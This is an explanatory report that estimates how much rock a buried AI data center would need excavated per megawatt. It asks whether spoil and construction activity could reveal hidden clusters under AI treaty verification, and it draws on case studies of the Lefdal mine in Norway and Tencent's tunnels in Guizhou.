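# Excavation, Spoil and Construction Activity as Signs of Buried Data Centers

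## What a buried data center is and why digging could reveal it

An underground data center is a computing facility below the surface, in a rock cavern, a covered pit, or an old mine or bunker. Governments began moving command computers into such places during the Cold War, and a few companies later began selling space in "data bunkers". The largest clusters that train AI models are above ground, where researchers can find them in satellite images and often count their cooling units. A state that wanted to hide a cluster or protect it from missiles might put it inside rock. It would have to dig out the rock, haul it away and leave it somewhere, and much of that work happens in the open. Whether an outsider could notice the digging and estimate from it how large a cluster the hole could hold depends first on what a cluster contains.

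### What an AI cluster contains

Training a large AI model takes thousands of specialized chips, which work together on one calculation for weeks or months and constantly exchange intermediate results. The chips use less than half of a cluster's electricity. Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026), in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, consider a cluster of 100,000 H100s, the Nvidia chip usually used as a yardstick. The chips alone draw about 70 megawatts (MW). The servers' ordinary processors, network cards and power supplies, plus the network switches, bring the total close to 150 MW.

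The network takes up a lot of space. One reference design for 8,192 chips has 256 switches that serve the racks and another 36 that connect those switches. Copper cables between racks reach about 3 meters, and the usual optical cables for the first layer of switches reach about 50 meters, so designers pack the racks tightly. That favors wide halls over a long thin tunnel, though an owner who cared more about secrecy than cost could probably make a tunnel work.

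People also have to get in to make repairs. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, the run had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours. Typical repairs in such clusters include unplugging and reseating a transceiver or cleaning dust off a fiber. A buried cluster therefore needs corridors, workshops, stores of spare parts and an entrance that stays in use. It also needs transformers and converters to bring the grid's voltage down to what servers can take, backup generators, and pumps and chillers to remove heat. Some of this equipment can stay outside, but whatever goes inside adds to the space that has to be dug out.

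Megawatts are a useful measure of a cluster because engineers size all of this equipment by electrical load, and because a building's power supply changes slowly while chips change every year or two. The convenient measure is IT power, the electricity the computing hardware can draw, excluding cooling and other overhead. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the largest sites, calculates total facility power in its *Methodology* by multiplying IT power by about 1.2 for big cloud companies such as Google and Amazon and by 1.4 for most others. A cluster with 150 MW of IT power would therefore need 180 to 210 MW from the grid or its own power plant.

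Epoch AI compares computing power in H100-equivalents. It adds up the peak 8-bit operations per second of all the chips at a site and divides the total by 1.979 × 10¹⁵, the peak for a single H100.

### Three sizes of cluster

The reference cases are clusters with 10 MW, 150 MW and 1,000 MW of IT power. The number of chips in each depends on the type of chip.

| IT power | H100s | or B300s | H100-equivalents with B300s |
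|---|---|---|---|
| 10 MW | 6,700 | 4,500 | 11,000 |
| 150 MW | 100,000 | 68,000 | 170,000 |
| 1,000 MW | 670,000 | 450,000 | 1.1 million |

The H100 column scales the estimate by Teague and colleagues. The other two columns scale figures from a real site, Meta's Los Lunas data center. Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* lists 53,100 of Nvidia's newer B300 chips there, equivalent to 134,000 H100s, running on 118 MW.

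A megawatt can run fewer B300s than H100s, because each B300 and its share of the server and network draw about 2.2 kilowatts, compared with 1.5 for an H100. But each B300 does the work of two and a half H100s, so computing power per megawatt rises by about 70%, from roughly 670 H100-equivalents to more than 1,100. Each generation of chips does more calculations per unit of energy, and Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, cite a gain of about 1.6 times a year. The owner of a buried data center can therefore fit a more powerful cluster in the same cavern each time the chips are replaced, without new digging that could reveal the change.

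The computing power a data center gets per megawatt depends on who made its chips as well as when. Epoch AI's figures work out to about 1,200 H100-equivalents per megawatt at CoreWeave's site in Norway, which uses Nvidia's B200, and fewer than 500 at Huawei's Horinger site in China, which uses mostly Huawei's own chips. A state without access to Nvidia's best chips might need more than twice the electrical power for the same computing power, and so perhaps a hole twice as large.

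Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranks Anthropic and Amazon's New Carlisle site in Indiana first, at about 1,037 MW in November 2026. Colossus 2 follows at 946 MW, then OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, at 824 MW. About 80% of such estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, so the ranking is uncertain. By computing capacity, Colossus 2 ranks above New Carlisle despite having less power, with an estimated 1.1 million H100-equivalents to New Carlisle's 818,000, according to Epoch AI.

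The 1,000 MW case is about as large as any data center now running, although Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin should pass 2,200 MW in 2028 if construction goes to plan. The 150 MW case would have matched Colossus 1, which was the world's largest AI data center in September 2024, when it reached about 100,000 H100-equivalents. The record for a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

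### Why hide a cluster, and why bury it

If several countries agreed to limit the size of training runs, inspectors could visit the declared data centers, count the chips and check what they had been doing. But a country could run forbidden training somewhere else, so most proposals for such agreements include some way to look for undeclared clusters or the chips to fill them.

An undeclared cluster can matter even if it is much smaller than New Carlisle. Scher and Thiergart describe a training run split among 20 sites with 5,000 H100s each. Each site would draw about 6 MW, as much as some 5,500 American homes, and they think a state that already had the chips could probably hide it. They would rather track chips from the factory onward than rely on finding buildings. Better algorithms also reduce the number of chips needed. At the rate of improvement they cite, about threefold a year, a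 model that took 10,000 H100s to train in 2022 would have taken about 1,000 two years later. The 10 MW case represents clusters of this kind, which are the hardest to find with any method that depends on seeing something large.

Even finding openly built data centers depends partly on what their owners disclose. Epoch AI usually starts from a company announcement, a news story or a permit, then checks images. It found a group of Amazon data centers in Mississippi by reading that they were in Madison County, scanning the county for freshly cleared land, and comparing the buildings with an Amazon site in Indiana. Its database covers an estimated 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90% interval from 30% to 79%. Most of the rest is presumably small, old or foreign rather than secret, so even a careful public search can miss a lot of ordinary computing capacity.

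Secrecy alone might not lead a state to build underground. Teague and colleagues consider mines and excavated cavities a more likely hiding place than the seabed, mainly because technicians can reach the machines, but they think an ordinary-looking industrial building would be easier still. Rock also protects the machines from weapons.

Attacks in 2026 illustrated that attraction. In early March, Iranian drones "directly struck" two Amazon Web Services data centers in the United Arab Emirates, the company said, and a drone that landed nearby damaged a third facility in Bahrain (Fortune, 2026). Cruise missiles later hit the Bahraini site, according to Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers*. Six months after the first strikes, Amazon concluded that it could not restore data stored only in one of its three Emirati zones, and its Bahrain region was effectively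 offline, according to *AWS 'Unable To Restore' Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026).

Six people familiar with the United Arab Emirates' planned 5-gigawatt AI complex told Reuters that the government was quietly revising the plan (*UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*, The Straits Times, 2026). *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre* (Stan, 2026) reports that a network of smaller, hardened sites would replace the single ten-square-mile campus near Abu Dhabi. *UAE infrastructure moves underground* (Warner, 2026) lists the complex among the projects that the country may build underground.

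Such plans are easy to understand given the money at stake. Under Epoch AI's rule of thumb of $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power, even the 150 MW case costs about $5.7 billion, including about $3.9 billion for servers and network equipment. But the Emirati complex is a public project with American partners. If governments start burying declared data centers to protect them from air attack, an analyst who spots a new cavern with a large power supply will have only a reason to ask questions.

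### Three ways to build underground

The most familiar method is to dig a tunnel into a hillside and widen it into halls. From above, an observer can see the portal (the place where the tunnel meets the surface), the work yard beside it, and the broken rock, which engineers call spoil, but not the halls. All the rock has to come out through one or a few portals, so traffic is concentrated there. The thick roof protects the halls well. The US government built the Cheyenne Mountain Complex in Colorado this way, inside a granite mountain, and has operated it since 1967.

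On flat or soft ground, a builder can dig a pit, put up a concrete structure in it and cover the roof with soil. This exposes far more during construction than tunneling into a mountain does, because the whole outline of the open pit is visible from above. Anyone with a sharp enough image can measure the floor area directly instead of estimating it from a spoil heap. Once covered, the site may look like disturbed ground and later like a field. Some of the spoil goes back on top as cover, so the remaining heap understates the size of the hole. The cover is thinner than the rock above a mountain tunnel, so a pit protects better against drones than against heavy bombs.

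The last option is to move into a space that already exists. *Inside the World of Underground Data Bunkers* (Miller, 2026) reports that most underground data centers do this. Iron Mountain's facility in Boyers, Pennsylvania, occupies a limestone mine that operated from 1902 to the early 1950s, and the Swedish internet provider Bahnhof runs its Pionen data center in a 1943 civil defense bunker about 100 feet under Stockholm. New digging in such a place may only involve widening a passage and leveling floors. In that case, the volume of newly excavated rock indicates almost nothing about the size of the cluster, and an analyst has to rely on power lines, cooling and traffic instead.

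### From megawatts to a satellite image

When a cavern is dug to house a data center, a satellite can record the heap of broken rock, the machines and the months of activity, all of which depend on the size of the cluster. The cluster's power determines how many racks and how much supporting equipment it needs, and therefore its floor area. Multiplying the floor area by the height of the halls and adding an allowance for access tunnels gives the volume of the hole, very roughly 4,000 cubic meters per megawatt. Rock takes up more room once broken, so the heap outside is bigger than the hole. The volume also determines how many rounds of blasting and how many truckloads the job takes, and therefore how long the site stays busy.

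An analyst would usually have to reason in the other direction, estimating megawatts from the size of a spoil heap. The estimate could be too low or too high. Trucks may have carried off part of the rock, in which case the hole is larger than it looks, or the hole may hold an ammunition store or a reservoir instead of computers. Errors also multiply, so if the floor area per megawatt and the height of the halls could each be off by a factor of 1.5, the volume could be off by a factor of 2.25.

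Even so, digging deserves attention because burial removes most of the usual clues. Epoch AI recognizes AI data centers from above by a combination of cooling units with fans around the building or on its roof, rows of backup generators, and a substation. Its cooling model already doesn't cover Amazon's standard buildings, which have no obvious fans outside. Burying a cluster could hide more of this equipment, though the cluster would still have to draw power and shed heat. But burial also adds excavation, and a surface data center of the same power involves nothing comparable.

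The steps in this inference rest on evidence of very different quality. Analysts can estimate a range for the excavated volume from rack sizes and hall heights, and check it against underground data centers that companies have already built. Contractors' records from road, rail and hydropower tunnels show how fast crews dig and what machinery they use, but those crews had no reason to hide, so a secret project could well go slower. Surveyors have tested how accurately they can measure a pile of rock from the air or from orbit. Their results give a margin of error for the heap's volume, but do not establish what came out of the ground or why.

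The closest evidence on whether anyone would notice the digging in practice comes from past underground projects, mostly military and nuclear. That record is biased toward successful detection because it cannot include sites that nobody has found. The few studies of hidden AI clusters can compare digging with other clues, such as power demand and chip shipments, but there is no publicly confirmed case to test their conclusions on.

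## Calculating floor area and rock volume per megawatt

The amount of rock that has to come out of the ground for a buried cluster is roughly the product of four numbers:

V = P × a × h × k

P is the IT power in megawatts. The floor area a is the square meters of cavern floor per megawatt, including the computer hall and the rooms that serve the computers. The height h is the average distance in meters from the excavated floor to the excavated roof. The factor k allows for access tunnels and for overbreak, the extra rock that comes away beyond the planned outline. V is the in-place volume, which is the volume of the rock before it is broken and also the volume of the hole. The heap outside will have about 1.5 times this volume.

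With working values of 300 m² per megawatt, 10 meters and 1.3, each megawatt takes 300 × 10 × 1.3 = 3,900 m³ of rock. The three inputs are round numbers and partly a matter of judgment. The floor area is the least certain, and it depends first on how much power fits into a rack.

### Racks and aisles

Servers sit in racks, steel cabinets a little taller than a person. The racks in Nvidia's current systems are about 0.6 meters wide and just over a meter deep, so each covers roughly 0.7 m². Aisles and space for other equipment take up most of the floor in a computer hall.

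Schneider Electric's *EcoStruxure™ Reference Design 100*, a plan for a small data center with 3.8 MW of IT power, describes two computer rooms. One holds only AI equipment, with 16 liquid-cooled racks that draw 73 kilowatts (kW) each and 16 air-cooled network racks that draw 40 kW each. Together they use 1.8 MW on 159 m² of floor, or 88 m² per megawatt. Each rack takes up about 5 m², including its share of the aisles, electrical cabinets and fans. The other room can hold a mix of 80 ordinary 12 kW racks and 30 denser ones. Each rack there takes up slightly less floor, 3.8 m², but the room needs 206 m² per megawatt because most of its racks draw so little power.

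Rack power has risen quickly since then. DataCentreNews UK lists reference designs at 40 kW per rack with air cooling, 73 kW with early liquid cooling, 132 kW for Nvidia's GB200 system and 142 kW for the GB300. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Kyber Galaxy* (2026) puts the newer Vera Rubin NVL72, which Nvidia says is in full production, at 156, 187 or 227 kW depending on its operating profile. It has the same rack footprint as the GB300, according to StorageReview's *NVIDIA Offers a Preview of What's Next for Gigawatt Scale AI Factories*, so the same floor area can draw up to 60% more power.

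A much bigger jump may follow with Nvidia's Kyber rack, which the company projected in 2025 would draw 600 kW, according to TechRadar's *Megawatt-class AI server racks may well become the norm before 2030*. Analysts at SemiAnalysis do not expect it until 2028 because of trouble with a large circuit board inside the rack, according to James's *Nvidia's Kyber rack for Rubin Ultra reportedly delayed to 2028* (2026). But Nvidia denied any delay, according to Li's *PCB midplane snags cast doubt on Nvidia's Kyber rack timeline* (2026), and in December Voltgrid News still gave the second half of 2027.

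In the Vera Rubin layout that DataCenterNews US describes, the racks that hold the AI chips share the hall with separate racks for networking, storage, ordinary processors and support. An older design indicates how much power these other racks use. Schneider Electric's *7392 kW, Tier III, ANSI, Chilled Water, Liquid-Cooled AI Clusters (NVIDIA GB200)* covers three clusters of 1,152 chips each, which together fill 48 racks. At 132 kW each, those racks draw 6,336 kW, which leaves about 1,060 kW, or 14% of the total, for everything else in the hall.

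If that share stays at 14%, the supporting racks draw 40 kW each, and every rack still takes 5 m², the hall shrinks like this:

| AI racks | Racks of all kinds per MW | Hall, m² per MW | Hall plus 250 m² of other rooms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 73 kW (Schneider Electric's AI room) | 18 | 88 | 338 |
| 132 kW (GB200) | 10 | 50 | 300 |
| 187 kW (Vera Rubin, middle profile) | 8 | 41 | 291 |
| 600 kW (Kyber, as projected in 2025) | 5 | 25 | 275 |

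Raising rack power from 73 kW to 600 kW shrinks the hall by more than 70% but the total by less than 20%. The last row probably underestimates Kyber's floor area, since a rack with that much power may well need more than 5 m² around it.

### Power and cooling rooms

The 250 m² in the last column covers everything outside the computer hall, mostly transformers, switchboards, battery units and cooling equipment. Denser racks do little to shrink these rooms, because a megawatt of servers needs the same transformer capacity and gives off the same heat whether it sits in five racks or fifty. Cooling also draws power, and Siemens planned its Vera Rubin reference design for a total of 136 MW to support 100 MW of IT power.

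In the small Schneider Electric plan, the two computer rooms take up 574 m² of the 3,058 m² total, or 19%. The remaining space, which probably includes the yard for the generators and chillers, comes to 650 m² per megawatt, far more than the 250 m² in the table. The design also has a lot of spare equipment so that technicians can service any part without shutting down the computers. It has 7.5 MW of battery-backed supply for 3.8 MW of servers, and about 10 MW of diesel generators.

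The owner of a secret training cluster could manage with less space. A training run can restart from its last saved copy after a power cut, so some owners would accept occasional stoppages in return for a smaller excavation. A 150 MW cluster can also share its spare units among many more racks than a 4 MW cluster can. These reasons support a figure well below 650 m², but not 250 m² specifically. But an owner who wanted the cluster to keep running through an air attack might install more backup than a commercial operator would.

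Power and cooling equipment is getting smaller too, though more slowly than the computers. One of Schneider Electric's newer battery units delivers 1.25 MW in a single frame and takes up 52% less floor than the industry average, according to TechFinitive's *The real message behind Schneider Electric and Nvidia's new blueprint*. That comparison comes from the vendor and covers only one of the many pieces of equipment a data center needs. Some of the gain in rack density also comes from moving equipment, such as power conversion, out of the computer rack, but that equipment still needs floor space elsewhere. Nvidia is offering a separate 800-volt power rack as an option for Vera Rubin, and the research firm TrendForce expects wider use with the next generation, according to TechNews' *NVIDIA 800V Power Rack 成 Vera Rubin 選用方案，預估至 Rubin Ultra 世代擴大採用* (2026).

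A state that cannot buy the newest systems may need more megawatts and more floor area per megawatt. Air-cooled servers are easier to obtain and install, but Schneider Electric notes that a cluster of them takes up more floor area than a liquid-cooled cluster.

### Published footprints

Two published estimates of the size of a hidden cluster look quite different because they include different things. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) says that a facility with 10,000 H100-equivalents and a heat load of about 10 MW fits in roughly 2,000 m². It credits the figure to Joshua Clymer, who tested software that picks out data centers in satellite images. The figure covers the building but not the cooling towers, which stand in separate arrays outside. This works out to 200 m² per megawatt.

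Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, considers 20,000 H100s that draw 32 MW from the grid. That includes a 60% addition for cooling, so the IT power is about 20 MW. The AI chips and their servers need at least 4,000 m², and cooling needs at least another 1,000 m². The floor area per megawatt of IT power is therefore at least 200 m² for the chips and servers, or 250 m² with cooling. Dividing the combined area by the full 32 MW would give only 156 m² per megawatt, which would appear to be less than Clymer's figure even with cooling included.

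| Estimate | Floor, m² | IT power, MW | Floor includes | m² per MW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schneider Electric, AI room | 159 | 1.8 | Racks and aisles | 88 |
| Clymer | 2,000 | 10 | Building without cooling towers | 200 |
| Parshall, accelerators | at least 4,000 | 20 | Accelerators | at least 200 |
| Parshall, with cooling | at least 5,000 | 20 | Accelerators and cooling | at least 250 |
| Schneider Electric, whole site | 3,058 | 3.8 | Computer rooms and all supporting space | 800 |

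Clymer and Parshall both give a floor area of 0.2 m² per H100 before cooling, but their figures may not be independent. Parshall cites Koopmanschap and Barten's paper for the claim that satellites can readily find facilities above 10 MW, and gives no separate source for the floor area.

The number of racks provides a rough check. Four eight-chip H100 servers draw about 40 kW and fill an air-cooled rack, so 10,000 chips need about 310 racks. At 3.8 to 5 m² per rack, they take up 1,200 to 1,600 m². That leaves 400 to 800 m² of Clymer's building for the network, the power equipment and everything else. The estimate is plausible, but space would be tight and most of the generators would have to be outdoors.

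Both estimates also assume an H100 uses about 1 kW, including its share of the server. The 1.5 kW in the reference cases also includes the network and is the load the builder has to plan for. Parshall instead uses what servers draw in practice, about 80% of their rating. At 1.5 kW per chip, the same buildings would hold 15 and 30 MW, and the floor area would drop to 133 m² per megawatt for Clymer and 167 m² for Parshall with cooling.

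The working value of 300 m² is therefore higher than either estimate of a hidden cluster, which seems reasonable because the cavern has to hold transformers, battery units, workshops and some backup power, none of which Parshall's minimum includes. The working value is also far below the 800 m² of the complete commercial design. Floor areas from underground data centers that companies have already built are a better test than any of these plans.

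### Height, tunnels and overbreak

A rack is only about 2.3 meters tall, but a hall needs room above it for cables, power lines, pipes and sometimes ducts for hot air. Six meters is enough for a single level with a low roof. Twelve meters leaves room for a second level, where a builder could put the electrical equipment. That would reduce *a*, which is the footprint of the cavern per megawatt and not the total area of its levels. Floor area and height are partly interchangeable, and their product is the volume, 3,000 m³ per megawatt under the working values.

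Cavern roofs are arched, so the average height is less than the height at the center. A hall 20 meters wide with 7-meter walls and an arch that rises another 4 meters has a cross-section of about 195 m². Dividing by the width gives an average height of 9.7 meters, close to the working value. A hall 30 meters wide with the same walls and the same shape of arch would average about 11 meters, but much of the extra space would be under the roof, where it is of little use for computers.

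The factor k varies between sites because the length of an access tunnel depends on the mountain and hardly at all on the computers. A tunnel 5 meters wide and 5 meters high that runs 500 meters into a hillside displaces 12,500 m³. In the 10 MW case, this adds 42% to the halls' volume of 30,000 m³. With 10% overbreak, k is 1.56, well above the working value of 1.3. In the 150 MW case, the same tunnel adds less than 3% to halls of 450,000 m³, which leaves most of the 30% allowance for overbreak, ventilation shafts and passages between halls. The working value suits the two larger clusters but is probably too low for a small one deep inside a mountain.

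### Volumes for the three clusters

The low case assumes a dense cluster under a low roof, with much of its equipment outside. The high case assumes an owner who wants generous backup, storerooms and workshops underground and has to dig a long access tunnel.

| | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Floor area per MW | 150 m² | 300 m² | 600 m² |
| Excavated height | 6 m | 10 m | 12 m |
| Factor for tunnels and overbreak | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.5 |
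| Volume per MW | 1,080 m³ | 3,900 m³ | 10,800 m³ |
| 10 MW | 10,800 m³ | 39,000 m³ | 108,000 m³ |
| 150 MW | 162,000 m³ | 585,000 m³ | 1.62 million m³ |
| 1,000 MW | 1.08 million m³ | 3.9 million m³ | 10.8 million m³ |

The central volumes correspond to solid cubes of rock about 34, 84 and 157 meters on a side.

The high case is ten times the low case, mostly because of floor area. Changing only the floor area moves the result from 1,950 to 7,800 m³ per megawatt, a factor of four. Changing only the height moves it from 2,340 to 4,680 m³, a factor of two, and changing only k moves it from 3,600 to 4,500 m³, a factor of 1.25. Firm evidence about the floor plan, such as a leaked drawing or an open pit, therefore narrows the estimate much more than knowing the exact length of the tunnel.

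All three inputs are unlikely to sit at the same extreme, particularly since a 12-meter hall can hold two levels and so needs less floor. If the inputs vary independently, the usual way of combining errors (adding the squares of their logarithms and taking the square root) narrows the range to about 1,600 to 8,100 m³ per megawatt, which is still a factor of five. The volume could also exceed the high case. Schneider Electric's whole-site figure of 800 m² per megawatt would give 10,400 m³ with the central height and tunnel factor, and more than the high case with a taller hall.

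Estimating a site's power capacity from its rock volume is just as uncertain. Even if an analyst knows that a site has produced exactly 585,000 m³ of in-place rock, all of it from a data center, the central estimate is 150 MW but the low and high cases range from 54 to 540 MW. The range of possible computing power is wider still because it also depends on the chips. Under the working values, a data center requires excavating about 5.8 m³ of rock per H100, or about 3.4 m³ per H100-equivalent if it uses B300s.

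### Cavern width and the rock between halls

The formula gives the cavern's volume, but its shape depends on the rock. Natural cracks cut rock into blocks. A wider roof has more loose blocks above it, and the rock between them bends more and carries more stress. Engineers often grade rock with the Q-system, which combines the spacing and roughness of the cracks with water and stress into a single score, Q. As a rule of thumb, the widest roof that will stand without support in a permanent cavern is about 2 × Q^0.4 meters. That is 13 meters in excellent rock (Q = 100), 5 meters in fairly good rock (Q = 10), and 2 meters in poor rock (Q = 1).

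Steel bolts and sprayed concrete allow much wider halls. The ice hockey arena at Gjøvik in Norway, built inside a mountain for the 1994 Winter Olympics, spans about 60 meters. But wider halls take longer to build and cost more, and they may not be possible in weak rock. A builder who needs a lot of floor area will usually dig several long parallel halls instead of one very wide one.

The builder has to leave a thick wall of rock, called a pillar, between neighboring halls. When crews remove rock, the weight it carried shifts to the rock on either side, and a pillar that is too thin can crack or collapse. Pillars are often about as wide as the halls, and wider in weak rock or at great depth.

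The 150 MW case needs 45,000 m² of floor, which could be split into ten halls, each 20 meters wide and 225 meters long. With 20-meter pillars between the halls, the site would be 380 meters across and cover 8.6 hectares, almost twice the floor area. In weaker rock, the builder might dig 17 halls, each 12 meters wide, with 24-meter pillars between them. The site would then be 588 meters across and cover 13 hectares.

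The crews leave the pillars in place, so the halls have the same volume in both layouts if their average height is the same. Each connecting passage, with a cross-section of 25 m² through a 20-meter pillar, adds 500 m³ of rock, so three passages through each of the nine pillars add 13,500 m³, or 3% of the halls' volume. Narrow halls also have more wall and roof per square meter of floor, which causes somewhat more overbreak, but the lower arch they need offsets part of it.

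An analyst who knows the area a site covers, perhaps from widely spaced portals or ventilation shafts, therefore cannot multiply it by the height to get the excavated volume. In the weak-rock layout, that would overstate the volume almost threefold. The pillars also lengthen the network's cable runs. Connections across two halls and the pillar between them quickly reach the 50-meter limit of the usual optical cables, so a cluster in weak rock may need longer and more expensive links.

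### Leaving equipment outside

An owner can excavate less rock by leaving generators and cooling equipment on the surface. Parshall's minimum for cooling is 50 m² per megawatt, and leaving that out of the cavern lowers the floor area to 250 m² and the volume to 3,250 m³ per megawatt. If moving the generators and main transformers to the surface frees another 50 m² per megawatt, the volume falls to 2,600 m³. The 150 MW cluster would then displace 390,000 m³ instead of 585,000 m³.

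In the extreme case, the owner cares only about protecting the chips and puts only the computer hall underground. At 50 m² per megawatt, with the height and tunnel factor unchanged, this requires excavating 650 m³ per megawatt, or about 98,000 m³ for 150 MW, well below the low case. A real hall would be larger because pumps and the last stage of power distribution have to stay close to the racks.

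Some equipment has to reach the surface. Diesel generators need air and produce exhaust, and the heat from the servers has to end up in outside air or water. Newer hardware makes it easier to remove that heat without a large cooling plant in the cavern. According to Nvidia, Vera Rubin racks accept water at 45°C, which is warm enough to be cooled in ordinary outdoor air by dry coolers, essentially large radiators with fans. That can eliminate the chillers, but the dry coolers stand in the open, where satellites can photograph them. Surface equipment is also exposed to attack, and a cluster that loses its cooling has to shut down even if every chip survives.

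### Splitting the cluster between sites

In the formula, volume is proportional to power, so splitting a 150 MW cluster into fifteen 10 MW sites leaves the total at 585,000 m³. Each site produces only 39,000 m³, and an observer who finds one learns little about the other fourteen. In practice the total rises because every site needs its own entrance. If each has a 500-meter access tunnel, the fourteen extra tunnels add 175,000 m³, or 30%. Each site also needs its own power connection, spare parts and repair crew.

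Whether the chips could still train one model together depends on the method. Ordinary training favors a single building because the chips constantly exchange results. In distributed training, each site works on its own copy of the model for a while and then exchanges updates with the others. How well this works with the largest models is uncertain, so Parshall relies on a simulation. Training a model with 10²⁷ calculations in two years takes roughly 20,000 H100s at a single site, or 10 to 12 sites with 2,048 chips each.

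At 1.5 kW per chip, the single site would need 30 MW and displace about 117,000 m³ of rock. Twelve smaller sites would displace about 12,000 m³ each, or 144,000 m³ in all, excluding long tunnels. A 500-meter tunnel would roughly double the excavation at each site. But 2,048 chips need only about 400 m² for their servers, around the area of a basketball court. An owner willing to split the cluster that far could put each part in an ordinary building instead of digging, unless they wanted protection from bombs.

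## Underground data centers that have been built

The working value of 300 m² of floor per megawatt comes mostly from plans for buildings above ground. A few companies have put data centers inside rock, and their published dimensions can be used to check this value. The floor area and the power that a company advertises often belong to different parts of the site, so the comparison takes some care. These sites are good evidence of what fits underground, but the companies built them openly and for profit, and a secret builder might choose a different kind of place and install different equipment.

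### Lefdal in Norway

The Lefdal Mine Datacenter opened in 2017 in a disused olivine mine beside a fjord in western Norway. Baxtel's *Lefdal Underground Mine* lists six levels with 75 chambers and 120,000 m² of potential floor space for customers' computers. The spiral road down from the entrance is 1,300 meters long, 14 meters wide and 8.5 meters high. On each level, chambers averaging 100 meters in length branch off a central corridor.

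An average chamber therefore has 1,600 m² of floor. The 120,000 m² probably counts only the floor of the mine itself, since that would make the chambers about 16 meters wide, which is believable next to a 14-meter road. If it counted three stories, they would be only about 5 meters wide. Data Center Map's *Lefdal Mine Datacenter* also lists a "total building size" of 250,000 m², which may include roads or upper stories.

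The power figures come in stages. DCD's *Data mining* (2025), a trade magazine's account of a visit, gives 80 MW for the first phase on level 3, 120 MW for the second phase on level 2, and another 200 MW that the company hopes to add on level 4. Level 1 holds only power and network equipment. Customers were using 80 MW in total. The floor area per megawatt depends heavily on which of these figures go into the division:

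| Floor counted | m² | Power counted | MW | m² per MW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All six levels | 120,000 | In use in 2025 | 80 | 1,500 |
| All six levels | 120,000 | First two phases | 200 | 600 |
| All six levels | 120,000 | All three phases | 400 | 300 |
| Levels 1 to 3 | 60,000 | First two phases | 200 | 300 |
| Levels 1 to 4 | 80,000 | All three phases | 400 | 200 |

The last two rows assume that all six levels are the same size. Levels 1 to 3 make the fairest comparison because they contain both the computers and their supporting equipment. The result equals the working value, but the exact match is luck. For example, if the 200 MW includes cooling, the IT power could be as low as 174 MW, because Lefdal guarantees that total power will not exceed 1.15 times IT power. At 174 MW, the ratio would be 345 m².

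Lefdal saves floor by stacking. Its data halls are separate buildings inside the chambers, and Capacity's *Data Centre of the Month* describes them as three stories tall. Each hall supplies 10 to 15 MW and has up to 800 m² of white space per story, according to DCD. That is 160 to 240 m² of white space per megawatt, but only 53 to 80 m² of cavern floor, about as little as a single-story hall full of Nvidia's GB200 racks would need. The company plans to raise its halls to 30 MW, Capacity reports, which would cut the footprint to 27 m² per megawatt. (DCD also gives the halls a width of 4 meters, which must be a mistake. An 800 m² story would then be 200 meters long, twice the length of an average chamber.)

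The height of the chambers is less certain. The halls are 12 meters tall, but iGuRu, a Greek technology site, mentions chambers of up to 16 meters. At 14 meters, levels 1 to 3 would have a volume of 840,000 m³. The spiral road could add as much as 155,000 m³, for a total of about 5,000 m³ per megawatt without the avenues, compared with 3,900 m³ per megawatt from the working values. The miners chose these dimensions to extract olivine, and a builder starting from solid rock would have no reason to dig the same shape, so the comparison only establishes that 200 MW of computers can fit in a hole of roughly the calculated size.

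Very little of the Lefdal site is visible from outside. The entrance blends into the rock face, and Mats Andersson, Lefdal's chief commercial officer, told DCD that no local resident had ever complained. The power and network rooms are underground, as are the heat exchangers, which pass the servers' heat to cold water from a fjord 500 meters deep. The site therefore doesn't need the banks of fans that identify most AI data centers from above. A hidden cluster beside deep water could avoid fans in the same way.

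Lefdal also rents space to many tenants, and its 80 MW does not power one large AI cluster. The site houses Olivia, a Norwegian research supercomputer with 304 Nvidia chips that draws 219 kilowatts.

### Tencent's tunnels in Guizhou

Tencent, the Chinese company that runs WeChat, built its Seven Stars data center inside a hill in Gui'an New Area, in the mountainous southwestern province of Guizhou. The company cut more than 30,000 m² of tunnels into the hill, which is 100 meters high, with five entrances about 15 meters tall, each divided into two floors, according to Deng, in *Tencent builds giant bomb shelter in remote Chinese province Guizhou*. The builders combined new excavation with natural caves, according to DCD. It is unclear how much of the space the caves provided, and Guiyang Municipal People's Government's *Gui'an data center wins Tien-yow Jeme Civil Engineering Prize* (2024)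 mentions only excavated chambers. The prize was in the tunnel engineering category, which suggests that most of the space was excavated.

The excavated volume depends on whether the 30,000 m² is the tunnels' footprint or their total floor area. Vertiv's *腾讯贵安七星T-Block数据中心*, a case study by the contractor that fitted out the tunnels, calls it tunnel area, which sounds like the footprint. Guiyang Municipal People's Government's *Gui'an's Tencent Qixing Data Center wins National Quality Engineering Award* (2024) calls it built-up area, which normally counts every floor. With two floors throughout, the footprint would be only 15,000 m². An arched tunnel 15 meters high at the center has an average height of perhaps 13 meters. With 10% for overbreak, the volume is between 215,000 and 430,000 m³, less any natural cavity. Five tunnels 15 meters wide would be about 200 meters long for the smaller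 volume and 400 meters for the larger. A hill only 100 meters high may not be wide enough for the longer tunnels, so the smaller volume seems somewhat more likely.

The computers in the tunnels use much less power than the space could support. The whole site can hold 300,000 servers, one-sixth of them in the tunnels, according to Xinhua's *China turns ancient caves into big data treasury* (2023). If those 50,000 machines are ordinary cloud servers that draw about 400 watts each, they need 20 MW, and the footprint is 750 to 1,500 m² per megawatt. At the working value of 300 m² per megawatt, the same tunnels could hold 50 to 100 MW of AI equipment. An analyst who measured the spoil correctly and applied the working values would overestimate the tunnels' current power use by a factor of about three to five, but would reasonably estimate what Tencent could install there later.

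Most of the site is above ground. It covers about 50 hectares and includes more data halls and staff housing, while the tunnels hold what Xinhua calls the company's most crucial data. Vertiv advertises the site's "high concealment", with the core equipment inside the mountain and nobody on duty there day to day. To ventilate the tunnels, the designers added wide vertical shafts that carry the servers' heat up through the hill like chimneys, according to Guiyang's government. Shafts like these stay open while the computers run, and the warm air leaving them might show up in infrared images.

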